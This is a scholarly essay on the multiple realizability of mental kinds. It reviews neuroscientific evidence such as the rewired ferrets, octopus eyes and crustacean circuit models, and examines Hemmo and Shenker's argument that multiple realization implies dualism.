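Most replies to Fodor accepted that mental kinds have varied physical realizers but disputed what follows from this. The evidence for that premise was thin. In 1972 it consisted of some facts about brain damage, an analogy with convergent evolution and a thought about machines. Nick Zangwill objected in 1992 that nobody had proved multiple realization across species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought animals with different senses and limbs have different patterns of causes and effects except at the coarsest level of description, so they may not share mental kinds. In the late 1990s, philosophers began to check the premise that mental kinds are multiply realized against neuroscience.

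### Brain maps across species

Putnam had written about physical-chemical states of the brain without saying what they are. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, a conference paper that they later expanded, replied that neuroscientists rarely work with such states. Neuroscientists usually use "brain state" to mean activity in some part of the brain, so which states count as the same depends largely on how they draw the borders between parts.

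Korbinian Brodmann drew the best-known borders between brain areas in 1909, using differences in cell types and in the thickness of the cortex's layers. He divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He also studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he took to correspond. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen divided the macaque's visual cortex, which covers roughly three of Brodmann's areas, into 32 areas. Only a minority of these could be identified by the look of the tissue. About half stood out because they contain an orderly map of the visual field, and connections with other areas helped to identify nearly all. Maps and connections matter to what an area does, so anatomists were already taking function into account when they drew the borders.

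Neuroscientists also apply results from one species to another. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin relied largely on studies of brain damage in monkeys when they proposed that one visual pathway deals with what an object is and another with where it is. Monkeys with damage to part of the "where" pathway could no longer use a landmark to choose a location. Others then extended the distinction to people. Bechtel and Mundale argued that such work would make little sense if each species realized vision in its own way. They drew the same conclusion about differences between people from brain imaging. Imaging signals are faint, so researchers average them over many people, and a result survives the averaging only if their brains have a lot in common.

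This is good evidence that mammals share neural mechanisms for vision, but it hardly bears on octopuses, because all of Brodmann's species were mammals. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that only similar traits that evolved separately can test multiple realization, not traits inherited from a common ancestor. Averaging also weakens the imaging argument, because it removes individual differences and so cannot show how large they were. In 2009 Kenneth Aizawa went further, arguing that even if mental kinds were multiply realized, researchers could still compare brains across species and use psychological function to map them.

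Bechtel and Mundale also proposed an explanation for why the premise had seemed obvious. People use a coarse description of hunger, on which a human and an octopus are both hungry because both look for food, but they compare the two brains in fine detail and conclude that the brains differ. If we describe hunger in as much detail as brains, including which foods the animal wants and how it gets them, octopus hunger is unlike ours too. The journal version, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), calls this a mismatch between a broad-grained and a fine-grained criterion.

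The charge is fair against examples that assume two animals' hunger is the same. But nobody has a common scale for comparing how finely we sort desires with how finely we sort nervous tissue. Sorting both more finely will produce a one-to-one match only if every difference between brains makes some mental difference, and whether it does is an empirical question. A critic of multiple realization therefore needs some principle for deciding which physical differences count.

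### Corkscrews and watches

In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro proposed that physically different things count as different realizations of a kind only if their differences affect how they perform its function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, and the difference between them plays no part in the pulling. Shapiro therefore denied that these are two realizations of a corkscrew. The same holds for two corkscrews that differ only in colour.

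He turned this into a dilemma. If two things do the same job using the same properties, they are one realization. If they use different properties, they are different kinds of thing, and scientists will find little to say about both except that they do the job. He called such laws "numbingly dull", giving the example that every mousetrap can be used to catch mice. In 2008 Colin Klein supported the point with a case from materials science, where few discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass.

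The second half of the dilemma is too strong as a general claim. Silver coins and shell beads are bad money for different reasons, yet Gresham's law is true of both and far from dull. Carl Gillett objected in 2003 that Shapiro had assumed a property and its realizers belong to the same object, whereas scientists explain a whole's properties by those of its parts. On Gillett's view, a corkscrew's rigidity depends on its atoms, and iron atoms and aluminium atoms could count as different realizers of that rigidity.

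Aizawa's reply of 2013 is more direct. Several properties can jointly realize a further one, and a change in one of them can compensate for a change in another. A wire illustrates the idea. Its resistance is

R = ρL/A

where L is its length, A is the area of its cross-section, and ρ measures how strongly the material resists current. For aluminium, ρ is about 1.6 times as large as for copper. An aluminium wire that is 1.6 times as thick in cross-section as a copper wire of the same length therefore has the same resistance. The two wires differ in properties that determine resistance, so they are not like corkscrews of different colours. They also have exactly the same resistance, and every law about resistance applies to both.

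A reductionist can answer that the wires do share a physical property, the value of ρL/A, which makes the case like temperature in a gas. Compensation refutes Shapiro's dilemma, but it doesn't show that the kind in question can't be reduced.

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later replaced the dilemma with explicit criteria, first in a 2012 article and then in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They summarized them for a wider audience in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

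1. As and Bs belong to the same kind in one science or model.
2. They belong to different kinds in another.
3. The features that separate them in the second science are among those that group them together in the first.
4. The differences that matter in the second science are distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind in the first.

Digital and analogue watches meet the requirement for multiple realization, which Polger and Shapiro summed up by saying that realizers must be "differently the same". A jeweller repairs them differently because their timekeeping mechanisms differ. An hourglass isn't similar enough to a watch to belong to the kind, and two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length are variants of one realization. If two systems work differently and their performance differs accordingly, they are only "differently different".

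The criteria make the dispute much easier to test, though not everyone accepts them. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks the fourth criterion would exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which a living system keeps performing a function despite changes in its mechanisms. Mark Couch pointed out that scientists within a field often disagree about how to classify things. Polger and Shapiro replied that they treat a science's classifications as fallible evidence of which kinds exist.

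### Ferrets with rewired brains

Ferrets are born at a very early stage of development, so a surgeon can redirect nerve fibres from a newborn's eyes to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, describes his laboratory's experiments with this procedure. The physical connections from the thalamus to the cortex stayed the same but now carried visual signals. The auditory cortex, which normally maps the one-dimensional surface of the cochlea, developed a two-dimensional map of the visual field. Many of its cells responded best to lines at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction, and their tuning was quantitatively indistinguishable from that of cells in the visual cortex.

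The arrangement of the cells was less normal. In the visual cortex, cells that prefer similar angles lie together, and the preferred angle changes steadily around points called pinwheels. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found about 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre in the rewired cortex and 4.5 in the normal visual cortex. According to Sur, the long-range connections between cells were intermediate between those of visual and auditory cortex.

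Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur asked whether such animals see with this cortex or hear with it. They trained ferrets to respond one way to lights and another to sounds, then showed them lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covers. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also tell apart striped patterns of different fineness, but with lower acuity than the normal visual pathway gives. *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts that the experimenters damaged the normal visual relay to check which route the signals took, and that the response to light disappeared when they destroyed the rewired cortex.

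A defender of multiple realization can say that one mental kind, seeing, occurs in visual cortex in most ferrets and in auditory cortex in the rewired ones. Polger and Shapiro reply that the realizers are alike where the rewired cortex resembles visual cortex, and that where it doesn't, the animals see worse, so the two groups are "differently different". Shapiro had argued in 2008 that the differences between the ferrets' brains "explain nothing more than differences in ferret visual properties".

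This seems right about acuity, but the tuning of single cells is harder to classify. The rewired cells match normal ones although the connections around them differ, which looks like a candidate for "differently the same". Yet Sur takes the match to suggest that similar mechanisms produce the tuning in both places, in which case the tuning has one realizer. *Against cortical reorganisation* is even more sceptical about any change of function. On its reading, the behaviour required only that the animals detect a visual signal, and the auditory cortex may have performed a generic computation on a new input. The experiment shows that a piece of cortex can make use of signals from another sense, but it doesn't supply a clear case of one mental kind with two relevantly different realizers.

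### Octopus eyes and mammal eyes

Octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, so comparing them avoids the objection about common ancestry. Both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image on a retina. Couch argued in 2004 that the two kinds of eye don't share a function in the strict sense that the argument against the identity theory requires. Their retinas, light-sensitive pigments and ways of focusing differ, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds.

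The criteria give different answers for different parts of the eye. Different pigments make the eyes sensitive to different light, so they are a plain case of "differently different". Focusing is another matter. For a thin lens, an object at distance u forms a sharp image at distance v behind the lens when

1/u + 1/v = 1/f

where f is the focal length. Suppose that a lens has a focal length of 10 millimetres and is focused on something far away, so the retina is 10 millimetres behind it. The animal now looks at something 200 millimetres away. An octopus moves its lens and keeps f the same. Solving for v gives about 10.5 millimetres, so the lens has to be half a millimetre farther from the retina. A mammal changes the shape of its lens and keeps v the same, and f must fall to about 9.5 millimetres. (The sizes are only for illustration, and real eyes are more complicated than thin lenses.)

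Both animals get a sharp image, and their focusing mechanisms differ in the feature that brings the image into focus. This satisfies Polger and Shapiro's requirement that the differences contribute to the sameness. But whether there is multiple realization depends on which function is chosen. Focusing has two realizers, while forming an image has much the same realizer in both animals, since each eye has a lens that bends light.

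According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro denied in their 2012 article that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects are a genuine case of multiple realization, but accepted in their 2016 book that they are. Focusing an image isn't a mental kind, however, so an identity theorist can accept any amount of variation in eyes, provided that the visual experience or the processing in the brain has one realizer.

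### A circuit in a crustacean's stomach

The clearest case of compensation in a nervous system comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of nerve cells that controls movements of a crustacean's stomach. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order. Physiologists often assumed that a circuit like this works only if the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its cells stay close to particular values.

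Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested the assumption with a computer model of three cells, one for each part of the rhythm. They combined different versions of each cell with different synapse strengths and simulated more than 20 million circuits. About 450,000 of them, roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals. Some of these circuits had widely different settings but virtually indistinguishable activity.

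The circuits satisfy the criteria rather well. They produce the same rhythm with different settings. These differences don't correspond to differences in the rhythm, but they do affect how it is produced, whereas a corkscrew's colour doesn't affect how it works. An identity theorist can object to the claim that the circuits are of different kinds. All of them have the same three cells, and a difference in the strength of a synapse might be more like a longer minute hand than a quartz display. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether physiologists have reason to treat two very different combinations of settings as different mechanisms, and the answer may vary with what they want to explain.

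Some settings can also vary more freely than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* starts from 100 model circuits with different settings but similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own electrical properties. So the rhythm can have many realizers, but within limits that physiologists can study.

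The simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm. Prinz and colleagues inferred that real animals may differ considerably from one another, but a model alone can't establish that they do. Neither a stomach rhythm nor focusing is a mental kind. The result still matters for psychology because it removes a reason to think that circuits must have the same settings to perform the same function, and the circuits that support mental life have the same kinds of cell property and synapse.

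Weiskopf (2020) offers evidence closer to psychology, from early vision in different species. He argues that diverse physiological mechanisms converge on the same functional properties, and that these mechanisms are distinct by the critics' own standards. He denies that the functions match only because vision is described in an artificially coarse way. He also thinks that convergence is compatible with general constraints on how cognitive systems evolve, so one can agree with Block that there are limits on realizers and still accept that there are several.

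### Variation within the human brain

If realizers varied within one species, local reduction would be much less useful. Philosophers have looked for such variation in brain imaging, where different people performing the same task often show activity in different areas, and even one person may do so on different occasions. Figdor (2010) argues in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* that neuroscientists already have a concept for this, degeneracy. In biology, it means that structurally different elements can perform the same function. The genetic code is degenerate because several triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. A cognitive function is degenerate if different structures can support it in one person at one time, in one person at different times, or in different people.

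Figdor doesn't count every degenerate system as a case of multiple realization. A person's two kidneys don't count because they are duplicates, and neither would two duplicate brain areas. She concludes that multiple realization in the brain is a viable empirical hypothesis, and that neuroscientists' use of degeneracy refutes Bechtel and Mundale's claim that neuroscientific practice assumes multiple realization is false. This is a good answer to their claim, but it is weaker evidence that any particular mental kind has several realizers. An area that is active in one person and not in another may reflect a different strategy for the task. Polger and Shapiro also note that some neuroscientists treat a single difference in connections as enough for a different structure.

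A dispute about colour vision concerned the fourth criterion. Aizawa and Gillett pointed out in 2011 that the light-sensitive proteins in the cones of the eye vary among people with normal colour vision. They argued that whether scientists split colour vision into a kind for each variant or keep a single kind with several realizers depends on the kind and on what the scientists' theories need. Polger and Shapiro answered that the variation in the proteins isn't distinct from individual differences in colour vision, so nothing here is "differently the same".

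Recovery from brain damage was one of Block and Fodor's original examples of multiple realization. Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, reviewed the current evidence and found no multiple realization in it. After a large stroke in the left hemisphere, a patient may show almost no activity in either hemisphere during language tasks. Over the following months, areas of the right hemisphere become active. On their account, the right-hemisphere connections existed all along, and the healthy left hemisphere had been inhibiting them. Recovery that depends on the right hemisphere is limited, and significant recovery occurs mainly when parts of the left temporal lobe survive and resume functioning.

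Their other main case is the visual cortex of blind people, which becomes active when they read Braille. Sighted volunteers who wore blindfolds showed the same activity after several days, and it stopped almost as soon as they took the blindfolds off. New connections could not have grown or disappeared that fast, so the pathway from touch to visual cortex must already have been there. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which also activates the visual cortex. The vOICe, a device that turns camera images into sound, can give some trained users a visual acuity above the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness.

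Maimon and Hemmo argue that none of these cases helps the defender of multiple realization. If the blind person's experience is a kind of vision, then one mental kind corresponds to one neural kind, activity in the visual cortex. If it isn't vision, there is no shared mental kind. They add that two kinds of experience with the same cortical activity would violate supervenience.

The supervenience argument doesn't work, because a Braille reader and a sighted person differ in much else besides the activity of the visual cortex, including the signals that reach it. A pathway that existed before an injury may also work by a different mechanism from the one it replaces. Maimon and Hemmo set an extremely high standard, since they count a kind as multiply realized only if its realizers share no relevant physical property. By that standard, watches might not be multiply realized, if someone found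 a suitable physical description that covers both digital and analogue ones. The standard fits the theory they defend, Hemmo and Shenker's flat physicalism, on which every kind is a shared aspect of physical states. Their studies do weaken the argument from adult recovery, but they bear less directly on children who develop language in the right hemisphere after early damage, which was the case that Block and Fodor used.

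### The molecules of memory

John Bickle argued in 2003 that philosophers had been looking at the wrong level, because the brains of different species differ greatly in overall anatomy but much less in the chemistry of their nerve cells. His main example was memory consolidation, the process that turns a fragile short-term memory into a lasting one. Experiments on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice implicated the same chain of molecules, which leads from cyclic AMP, a messenger inside the cell, to CREB, a protein that switches genes on. By altering a single protein in the chain, experimenters bred animals that formed normal short-term memories but couldn't make them last. The biologists Josh Dubnau and Tim Tully suggested that CREB may be a "universally conserved molecular switch" for long-term memory.

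Bickle expected more cases like this, for evolutionary reasons. The parts of a protein that matter most to its function change slowest, and they change even more slowly in "housekeeping" proteins, which carry out basic functions in many tissues. Species should therefore still share the molecules that their common ancestor had. Since a mental state can affect behaviour only by engaging these molecules, he concluded that mental kinds should generally have shared mechanisms.

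Aizawa replied in 2007 that the proteins in the chain, and the genes that encode them, differ from species to species. By Polger and Shapiro's criteria this may not be enough for multiple realization, because a difference in sequence that does not change what a protein does is like the difference between steel and aluminium corkscrews.

Bickle's evolutionary argument creates a more serious problem for him. If the molecules do basic work in many tissues, the chain can be active in cells that have nothing to do with memory. Its activity might then be necessary for consolidation but not sufficient, and an identity requires both. To exclude such cells, we have to mention the circuits in which the chain operates, and those circuits differ between species. The hippocampus is important for memory in mammals, whereas bees rely on structures called mushroom bodies. Consolidation may thus have one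 component shared across these animals even if memory as a whole has several realizers.

Polger, a leading critic of multiple realization, used the bee example in his 2024 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, where he wrote that memory "is probably multiply realizable, and water is not".

### Actual creatures and possible ones

The evidence from actual creatures supports a mixed view. Mammals share much of the neural machinery of perception, and the usual examples of radical variation within one human brain are weak. Variation in the detailed settings of circuits is much better supported, and memory in insects and mammals is a plausible case of a mental kind with different realizers. If that case is genuine, it refutes the theory that Putnam attacked, but it doesn't show that Fodor was right to expect psychological kinds to rarely match neural ones. None of these studies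 settles whether an octopus's hunger or pain has the same realizer as ours, although that example began the argument.

Polger and Shapiro defend only a modest identity theory. They expect some psychological kinds to be identical with neural kinds and others to have several realizers, and they expect some neural kinds to have several molecular realizers. Umut Baysan objected in 2018 that this makes the contest unequal, because functionalists have to defend a claim about all mental kinds and identity theorists a claim about only some. Ronald Endicott objected in 2017 that their book offers few if any examples of the identities they defend. Both objections have force, because one can show that a supposed case of multiple realization fails without finding the neural kind that every instance shares.

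Baysan also wanted more attention to possible realizers, which can refute an identity that is supposed to hold necessarily. Polger and Shapiro answer that claims about possibility need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases. But a lack of actual cases would be weak evidence of impossibility, because all the animals studied so far evolved on one planet from common ancestors and are a small, biased sample of the systems that natural laws allow.

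Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) gives a better reason for doubt about possible realizers. Like Block, Cao holds that function limits the possible realizers. She points to neuroscientists' findings that brains do far more than send all-or-nothing electrical signals. If being in pain involves some of these other activities, a device that copied only the electrical signals would not be in pain. In that case, Putnam's bet looks much less favourable than it did in 1967. This conclusion depends on how much of the brain's activity belongs to the function that defines the mental kind, and functionalists disagree about that.

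Guest, Blokpoel and Van Rooij (2026), in *What the Func?*, try to remove this source of vagueness. They define several meanings of "function" in cognitive science and use them to define multiple realizability formally. They also deny that multiple realizability concerns only the level at which a theory states what a system computes.

Whether two people perform the same function depends on how "function" is defined. For example, one person might find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. If the function is the relation between question and answer, they realize the same function in different ways. If it is the procedure, they perform different functions, and any realizer of the first person's function has to add the numbers one at a time. Guest and colleagues want to relate multiple realizability to other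 constraints, such as metabolic ones. A limit on energy might rule out one of the two procedures in a living brain but not in a machine with a larger energy supply.

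## The claim that multiple realization implies dualism, 2020 to 2022

Suppose neuroscientists found a mental kind whose realizers had nothing relevant in common. Fodor would have welcomed this as support for his view of the sciences, and he saw no threat to physicalism in it. Hemmo and Shenker argue in *Why Functionalism Is a Form of 'Token-Dualism'*, circulated from 2020, that the discovery would refute physicalism. Shenker made an earlier version of the argument in *Flat Physicalism: Some Implications* (2017), and Hemmo and Shenker defend it against objections in *Flat Physicalism* (2022).

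Kim had already argued that multiple realization leaves psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a charge that McClamrock rejects in *Emergence Unscathed*. Hemmo and Shenker go further and argue that multiple realization logically implies dualism, by which they mean any view on which there are facts beyond those of physics. They don't use the word as an insult. They consider it an empirical question whether any mental kind is multiply realized.

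### Microstates and aspects

The philosophers of physics Hemmo and Shenker start from a simplified universe that classical mechanics describes completely. Its microstate at any moment is the exact position and velocity of every particle. Given the masses and constraints such as the total energy, the laws of motion fix the microstates at all other moments. If physics is complete, a biologist who describes this universe must be describing its microstate in less detail, without adding facts to it. Hemmo and Shenker call what such a partial description picks out an "aspect" of the microstate.

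Temperature is their model. Imagine three tiny samples of gas, each with three atoms of the same mass. (A real sample has vastly more atoms, and the speeds, in hundreds of metres per second, are only for illustration.)

| Sample | Speeds of the atoms | Sum of the squared speeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 8 | 81 |
| B | 4, 4, 7 | 81 |
| C | 1, 4, 7 | 66 |

Samples A and B have the same mean kinetic energy, which is the aspect that matters for temperature, and C has less. Atom by atom, though, C is closer to A and to B than they are to each other, because it shares two speeds with each of them and they share only one.

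A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share an aspect. A gas is in only one of these microstates at any moment, and a thermometer interacts with that one. We can therefore find out how hot the gas is without knowing which other microstates would have been equally hot. In flat physicalism, a token belongs to a kind because it has the right aspect, and two tokens are of the same kind if and only if they share that aspect. Pain would be an aspect of the brain, or of whatever else in the body turns out to matter.

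On this definition, type identity is compatible with any amount of variation in the details. Hemmo and Shenker complain that philosophers since Putnam have often taken type identity to require that entire microstates match. This is unfair to Putnam, who asked only for one physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals and octopuses could both be in.

Every microstate has infinitely many aspects. Our sense organs respond to some of them, and evolution presumably favoured creatures that respond to aspects with regular behaviour. The special sciences look for these aspects and describe their regularities, which can look quite unlike the laws of physics. Suppose a system has four microstates and always goes from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. A scientist who can tell only odd from even will find a strict law, that odd is always followed by even. With the same underlying physics,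 a scientist who can tell only low (1 or 2) from high (3 or 4) will find that low is followed sometimes by low and sometimes by high.

Fodor asked why there is anything except physics. Hemmo and Shenker answer that other sciences exist because no one could calculate the useful aspects from the microstate. The world is too complex, and the calculation would itself be a process in the world it was meant to predict.

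### Three tokens and a list

Hemmo and Shenker's main argument concerns three tokens, A, B and C, of which only A and B belong to a special-science kind M. They ask what fact makes this so. If the microstate of the universe is all there is, it must contain that fact.

A and B may share a physical aspect that C lacks. If so, M is that aspect, even if it is so complicated that scientists never find it. Hemmo and Shenker think multiple realization is genuine only if A and B share no relevant aspect. They therefore require all three tokens to be equally unlike one another. B must not resemble A more than C does, even roughly, because a rough resemblance would also be a shared aspect.

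Fodor's "immortal econophysicist" could have answered with a list of M's members. Hemmo and Shenker reply that a list records a grouping without explaining why it includes A and B but not C. In their 2022 paper they turn this into a dilemma. If the list exists physically, for instance in people's brains, then the kind is an aspect of a larger system that includes those brains. If it doesn't, some non-physical fact decides what belongs to M, and Laplace's Demon, an imaginary being who knows every physical fact, could not tell whether A was a case of M.

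### How The Device sorts money

Hemmo and Shenker use Fodor's example of money to show how a larger system can supply the missing fact. They take a string of wampum (A), a dollar bill (B) and a chair (C), and assume that the three are equally unlike one another. They then add a further physical system, "The Device", which starts in a ready state and interacts with one of the three. If it interacts with the wampum or the bill, its pointer indicates "this is monetary exchange", and if it interacts with the chair, its pointer indicates the opposite.

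The combined system of wampum and The Device has the same pointer position as the combined system of bill and The Device, even though by assumption wampum and bills have nothing relevant in common for The Device to measure. Being money is a feature of these combined systems, so the kind has a single physical basis. It seems multiply realized only if we forget The Device, which is easy to do because we are The Device. Growing up in a society puts our brains into a state in which coins and bills both make us think of money.

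Hemmo and Shenker admit that such a device may look "strange or even conspiratorial", and in 2022 they compare its uniform response to pre-established harmony, the old doctrine that mind and body run in step without affecting each other. They concede too much. A vending machine responds alike to coins and notes if an engineer has wired its coin slot and note reader to the same light. People, similarly, learn from others what counts as money.

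A forged bill is a harder case for the account. A good enough forgery puts everyone who handles it in the same state as a real bill does, but it still isn't legal money. So being money can't consist only in the reaction of the person looking at it. Hemmo and Shenker could enlarge the system again to include the mint, the law and the history of the bill. But then the larger system around the wampum is a Dutch colony in 1641, and the one around the bill is the United States and its Treasury. Somebody would have to show that those two systems share a suitable aspect, and the pointer no longer supplies one.

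Hemmo and Shenker apply the same treatment to temperature. Temperature can be defined by mean kinetic energy in an ideal gas, but the formula is different for a gas whose molecules attract one another, and different again for a system of quantum spins. Some philosophers have concluded that the three systems have nothing physical in common. If so, they answer, the systems share the reading on the thermometer. The definition of temperature by entropy and energy suggests a simpler reply, that the three systems share a physical property even without the thermometer.

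### Why The Device cannot handle pain

Suppose next that a human being (A) and an octopus (B) feel exactly the same kind of pain, although their microstates share nothing relevant. Hemmo and Shenker see three ways to account for this and reject the first two.

1. An outside Device responds alike to the human and the octopus. Being in pain is then a feature of the human together with The Device, so there would be no fact about whether you are in pain until something examined you. They find this unacceptable.
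2. There is no Device. A and B then have nothing relevant in common, and if the physical facts are all the facts, they don't form a kind.
3. A and B share something that isn't physical.

Shenker had supported the first rejection with a regress argument. The observer of money is separate from the money, but when the kind is a mental state, the thing observed is already an observer, and adding a second one raises the question of what makes the second observer's states alike. If two states of the last observer can share a physical aspect, then so can two states of the first. The 2022 paper makes a similar point about heat. We can explain what heat is by saying that it causes the sensation of heat in us, but we can't explain the sensation by saying that it causes a sensation of the sensation.

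That leaves the third option, in which the non-physical element must be present in each token, because a person can feel pain whether or not any octopus has ever existed. Hemmo and Shenker call this token dualism. It contradicts token physicalism, which Fodor thought he could keep while giving up type identity.

Hemmo and Shenker also conclude that supervenience is not enough for physicalism. Suppose some tokens have aspect P, others have aspect Q, and all of them are in pain. Any creature physically just like one of them is in pain too, so pain supervenes on the physical. Hemmo and Shenker say a further fact is needed to group the Ps with the Qs. If they are right, the relation between theories that Gyenis proposes would not be enough for physicalism either, since it is also a form of supervenience.

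On Shenker's view, biological and economic kinds can at least appear to be multiply realized because of The Device, but the same appearance in psychology must come from a mistake, unfinished research or a hidden dualism. Hemmo and Shenker add that belief in multiple realization holds science back, because it discourages researchers from looking for what the cases share. This is a weak argument, since neuroscientists can look for a common mechanism without being sure one exists, and a failure to find it would be informative.

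### A gap in the argument

Hemmo and Shenker's pain example conflicts with their claim that every mathematical function of the microstate represents one of its aspects. One such function has the value 1 for every microstate with P or Q and 0 for all others. By their definition it represents an aspect, and every token in pain has that aspect. Such a function exists whenever pain supervenes on a creature's microstate, so supervenience would imply type identity and leave nothing for dualism to explain.

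They notice the difficulty. If any two microstates share some aspect, they write, multiple realization is impossible by definition, so they consider only relevant aspects, those that might explain why the tokens belong together. This keeps the argument from being trivial but weakens its last step. If A and B share no relevant aspect, it doesn't follow that a fact is missing from the physical description. The physical fact that settles the matter may just be that each has P or Q, even if that is unilluminating. Laplace's Demon could check this using only physical information.

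Hemmo and Shenker can answer that the Demon would first have to know that pain goes with "P or Q" and not with, say, "P or R". Why it goes with one and not the other is a good question, similar to the one Smart's parsimony argument raised about laws linking sensations to brain processes. But flat physicalists can also be asked why pain goes with their single aspect. They answer that identities need no explanation, and they quote a parable by the philosopher David Papineau, in which one group of historians studies Mark Twain and another studies Samuel Clemens. When the historians discover that they have been studying the same man, they can ask why he had two names, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. If this answer works for a single aspect, it seems to work for "P or Q" too. The remaining objection is that a list is a poor candidate for a kind. Putnam, Fodor and Kim all had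 doubts of that sort, but none of them concluded that each pain has a non-physical ingredient.

### Whether a shared function is a physical aspect

Functionalists group A with B because both play the same role. Hemmo and Shenker describe functions in terms of sequences of microstates, and two physical histories have the same functional structure if their steps correspond. They then ask again whether the two share a physical aspect. If they do, functionalism is a version of type identity, and otherwise something else has to group them. The title of their paper overstates this result, because by their own reasoning functionalism is a form of dualism only if a shared function is not a physical aspect.

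Block's two machines for telling odd from even, one made of gears and the other of circuits, are a good test. In classical mechanics, a system's microstate and the laws fix what it would do after any given push, so what each machine would do on receiving a 1 is a function of its microstate. Shenker accepts a similar point, writing that if A and B had a common causal power to affect another system in a certain way, they would share a physical property and would not be heterogeneous. By that standard, the two machines share a physical aspect. A human being and an octopus also share one if both satisfy a definition of pain like Butterfield's, on which pain is having some physical property with the right causes and effects.

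One complication is that the inputs and outputs must be physically alike. If the gears ring a bell for "odd" and the circuits light a lamp, the same question arises about bells and lamps, and Hemmo and Shenker leave open whether inputs and outputs can be multiply realized. Another complication comes from a result, going back to Putnam's work of 1988, that every open physical system of everyday size carries out more than one computation at once. Hemmo and Shenker infer that a brain's physical state does not settle which computation is the mental one, and that functionalism therefore violates even supervenience. Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. A functionalist has to say which computation counts as the mental one, and if the rule for choosing it is physical, the shared function is a physical aspect again.

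The view therefore allows what most defenders of multiple realization meant, under another name. Putnam and Block wanted to allow that creatures with very different insides could share a mental state because they share an organization. Hemmo and Shenker remark that some people already use "multiple realization" for tokens that share one aspect and differ in others, and they see no point in arguing about the term.

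Hemmo and Shenker's physical kinds are also much broader than Fodor's. Fodor counted a kind as physical only if it figures in the laws of physics. In flat physicalism any aspect can count, and Hemmo and Shenker say that even being a pub or a tub comes down to physical aspects, probably of systems that include human observers. So Fodor could be right that money figures in no law of physics, and Hemmo and Shenker could also be right that money is a physical aspect of something. They disagree about whether finding such an aspect is enough for reduction.

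### Views that keep both

Several philosophers accept much of this picture and reject the choice between type identity and dualism. Piccinini's view is the closest. In *An Egalitarian Account of Composition and Realization* (2022), he holds that neither wholes nor their parts are more fundamental, and that neither reduces to the other. In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, which introduces his 2020 book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, he also describes higher-level properties as aspects of their realizers. The parts of a ship do everything that the ship does, and they also do other things, such as holding one another together. Piccinini thinks the aspect view explains multiple realizability, because tokens of one higher-level type can be aspects of many different types of mechanism. Hemmo and Shenker would call the same situation type identity. Piccinini thinks levels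 are real and flat physicalism denies it, but apart from that it is difficult to find a case where the two sides' descriptions would differ in more than wording.

Stephen Yablo's 1992 proposal, which *Determining the Mental to Physical Relationship* (2025) discusses, is similar. Yablo compared the mental and the physical to red and scarlet. Scarlet is one specific way of being red, and a particular neural property would be one specific way of being in a mental state. Scarlet things and crimson things are both red, and nobody thinks they need a non-physical ingredient to be red. The comparison is encouraging, but scarlet and crimson are also similar colours, and the parties dispute whether the neural states of humans and octopuses are alike in any comparable sense.

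Melnyk formulates physicalism without type identity. On his account, everything that isn't itself physical must be physically realized, which is a stronger condition than having a physical realizer. A soul might realize a functional state, and a physical state might do so only with the help of some non-physical law. He rules out both cases by requiring that the realizing state play its role as a matter of logical necessity, given the physics. This answers the question about A, B and C, because physics guarantees that A and B each meet the condition that defines pain, and C doesn't meet it. A flat physicalist will say that meeting the condition is then an aspect that A and B share.

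Butterfield argues in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) that multiple realizability is no objection even to notions of reduction as strong as Nagel's. Ben-Menahem, by contrast, defends non-reductive physicalism in *Levels of Reality and Levels of Description* (2022), a chapter in a collection that Hemmo and Shenker helped to edit. She argues against Kim that critics like him fail to distinguish levels of reality from levels of description. The distinction is also useful against Hemmo and Shenker, because if psychology and physics are two ways of describing the same events, sorting those events differently need not add anything to them.

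### Kinds that depend on relations

Hemmo and Shenker's argument would be strongest if things could form a kind only by being alike in themselves, but many kinds don't require this. The oldest person in one village and the oldest person in another may be no more alike than any two villagers, but the physical facts about everyone's age settle who belongs to the kind. Hemmo and Shenker accept that physical facts can settle what counts as money in this way, once the surroundings are included. They don't accept this for pain because they take the relevant surroundings to be an outside observer.

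The relations could instead lie within the creature. The firing of certain nerve fibres might be pain because of how the rest of the nervous system responds to it, and Putnam accordingly treated pain as a state of the whole organism. On this view, no outside observer is needed. Hemmo and Shenker say briefly that a creature measuring itself would lead back to one of the options they have rejected. This is true if the responses of the human and the octopus have nothing in common, not even functional organization, but few functionalists would accept that description of the case.

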